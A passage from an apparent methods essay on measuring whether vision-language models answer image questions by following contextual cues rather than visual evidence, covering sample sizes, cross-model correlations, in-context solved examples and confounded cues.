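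That is enough to detect one gap, but telling the explanations apart requires comparing the gaps. Finding a significant gap in one test but not in the other does not show that the gaps differ. If 70 and 60 per cent of answers survive when the cue is broken, but 70 per cent survive in both groups when the appearance is changed, detecting the difference between the gaps takes about 680 answers per group. This assumes that the two results for each question are independent. If the same questions tend to survive both changes, fewer answers are needed.

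Sorting errors also raise the number of answers needed. If a tenth of the answers in each group belong in the other, the survival rates become 69 and 61 per cent, and detecting even the single gap between them takes about 557 answers per group.

Finding enough answers of both kinds may be harder than testing them. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of familiar questions correctly, and a quarter of its correct answers follow the cue. The experimenter would then need 1,780 questions to get 1,424 correct answers, 356 of which follow the cue. Each question needs at least three successful image edits: one to sort the answer, one to break the cue and one to remove the clock. If each edit succeeds 86.6 per cent of the time, about 65 per cent of questions will get all three, so the experimenter should start with about 2,700.

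Some models would need far more correct answers. In Zhou and colleagues' test of altered counts, at most seven of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 138 correct answers followed the evidence. At that rate, the model would have to give about 7,000 correct answers to produce 356 that followed the evidence. A task on which it follows the evidence more often would be a wiser choice.

A comparison across models asks a different question, whether models with more cue-following answers lose more accuracy when the cue breaks. Familiar accuracy has to be held fixed, so the result is a partial correlation. To detect one of size r, the number of models needed is about

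n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / (½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)))]² + 3 + k

where k is the number of variables held fixed. With r = 0.3 and k = 1, this is about 86 models. The 40 models of Mohammad and Younis would be enough to detect a partial correlation of about 0.44, and nine would need one of about 0.85. Models from the same family also resemble each other, so 86 models from five developers would provide less information than the formula assumes.

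### Changing the reason on the same question

Even with all these safeguards, the questions a model answers by following a cue may differ from those it answers by following the evidence in ways nobody has measured. The best way to test whether wrong reasons cause the failures would be to change the model's reason for an answer while keeping the question the same.

Wang and colleagues may have found a way, which is to put solved examples in the prompt, such as a picture of a five-legged dog with the correct leg count, without further training. With 16 examples, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL became 27.2 points more accurate on altered pictures and only 2.9 points more accurate on ordinary ones. The 32-billion version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The models could therefore use the visual evidence better than their first answers suggested.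 The smaller versions gained less, and their gains were less specific to altered pictures.

Counting shows most clearly what may have happened. Suppose a model counts the legs in a proportion w of cases and otherwise gives the usual number, and its counts are correct with probability a. Then

accuracy on ordinary animals = w × a + (1 − w)

accuracy on altered animals = w × a

Raising w improves accuracy on altered animals but lowers it on ordinary ones, unless the model counts perfectly. The 32-billion version gained 32.6 points on altered animals and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones. Under the simple model used here, that implies a = 32.6/(32.6 + 7.0), or about 82 per cent. The larger version's changes, +29.4 and −6.3, give the same figure. The agreement could be a coincidence, but both results are consistent with the models switching from a usually reliable cue to evidence they read imperfectly.

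However, the solved examples may have taught the models to expect unusual answers, because half of them, where possible, showed altered pictures. Expecting an unusual number of legs isn't enough to identify the right number, but it may help. One control would be to use the same number of solved examples with only ordinary pictures, and another would be to shuffle the examples' answers. Wang and colleagues found that shuffling the answers made little difference to the smaller models, which suggests that those models hardly used the content of the examples.

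To add this method to the three retests, the experimenter would ask each question with and without the solved examples under every change. If wrong reasons cause the failures, and the examples make the model use the banana, more answers should stay correct when the banana is on the tree. The examples should not produce a similar increase when the clock is removed, and they might make fewer answers stay correct when the photograph is blurred.

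### Cues that are hard to separate

Real bananas are mostly yellow, so the question's wording usually supports "yellow", as the kitchen does. A model that relies on both cues may give the same answer when the banana moves to a tree, because the wording hasn't changed, and the experiment would then make a bad reason look harmless. To avoid this, the experimenter can break each cue alone and then both together, which takes four versions for two cues and eight for three, counting the original. Adding up the separate effects isn't a safe substitute, because in Mohammad and Younis's Waterbirds tests that sum often overstated the combined harm, and in 8 per cent of cases understated it by more than 10 points.

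Some cues can't be separated from the evidence. To make a bird's usual number of legs conflict with the number in the picture, the experimenter has to change the legs, which is the same edit used for the sorting. Alzahrani and colleagues kept the background, lighting and viewpoint the same when they made such pairs, but this kind of edit still can't test the sorting independently. The design works best for cues that are physically separate from the evidence, such as the scene or a label.

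Other questions can be changed without repainting. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mirrors photographs so that "left" becomes "right", and takes similar accuracy on both versions as a sign that mirroring adds no difficulty. It keeps only the pairs that a model answers correctly both times, which suits its purpose but would discard most of the cue-following answers here. *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (2021) keeps the photograph unchanged and uses GQA's record of which objects are where to rewrite the question so that the answer changes. Rewriting may introduce new wording cues, so these questions also need matched controls.

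The hardest cues to rule out are those that nobody has thought of. If a model answers "green" for the recoloured banana in the kitchen, the kitchen did not determine its answer, but the model might have taken the colour from the banana's reflection in the worktop, which the image editor also recoloured.
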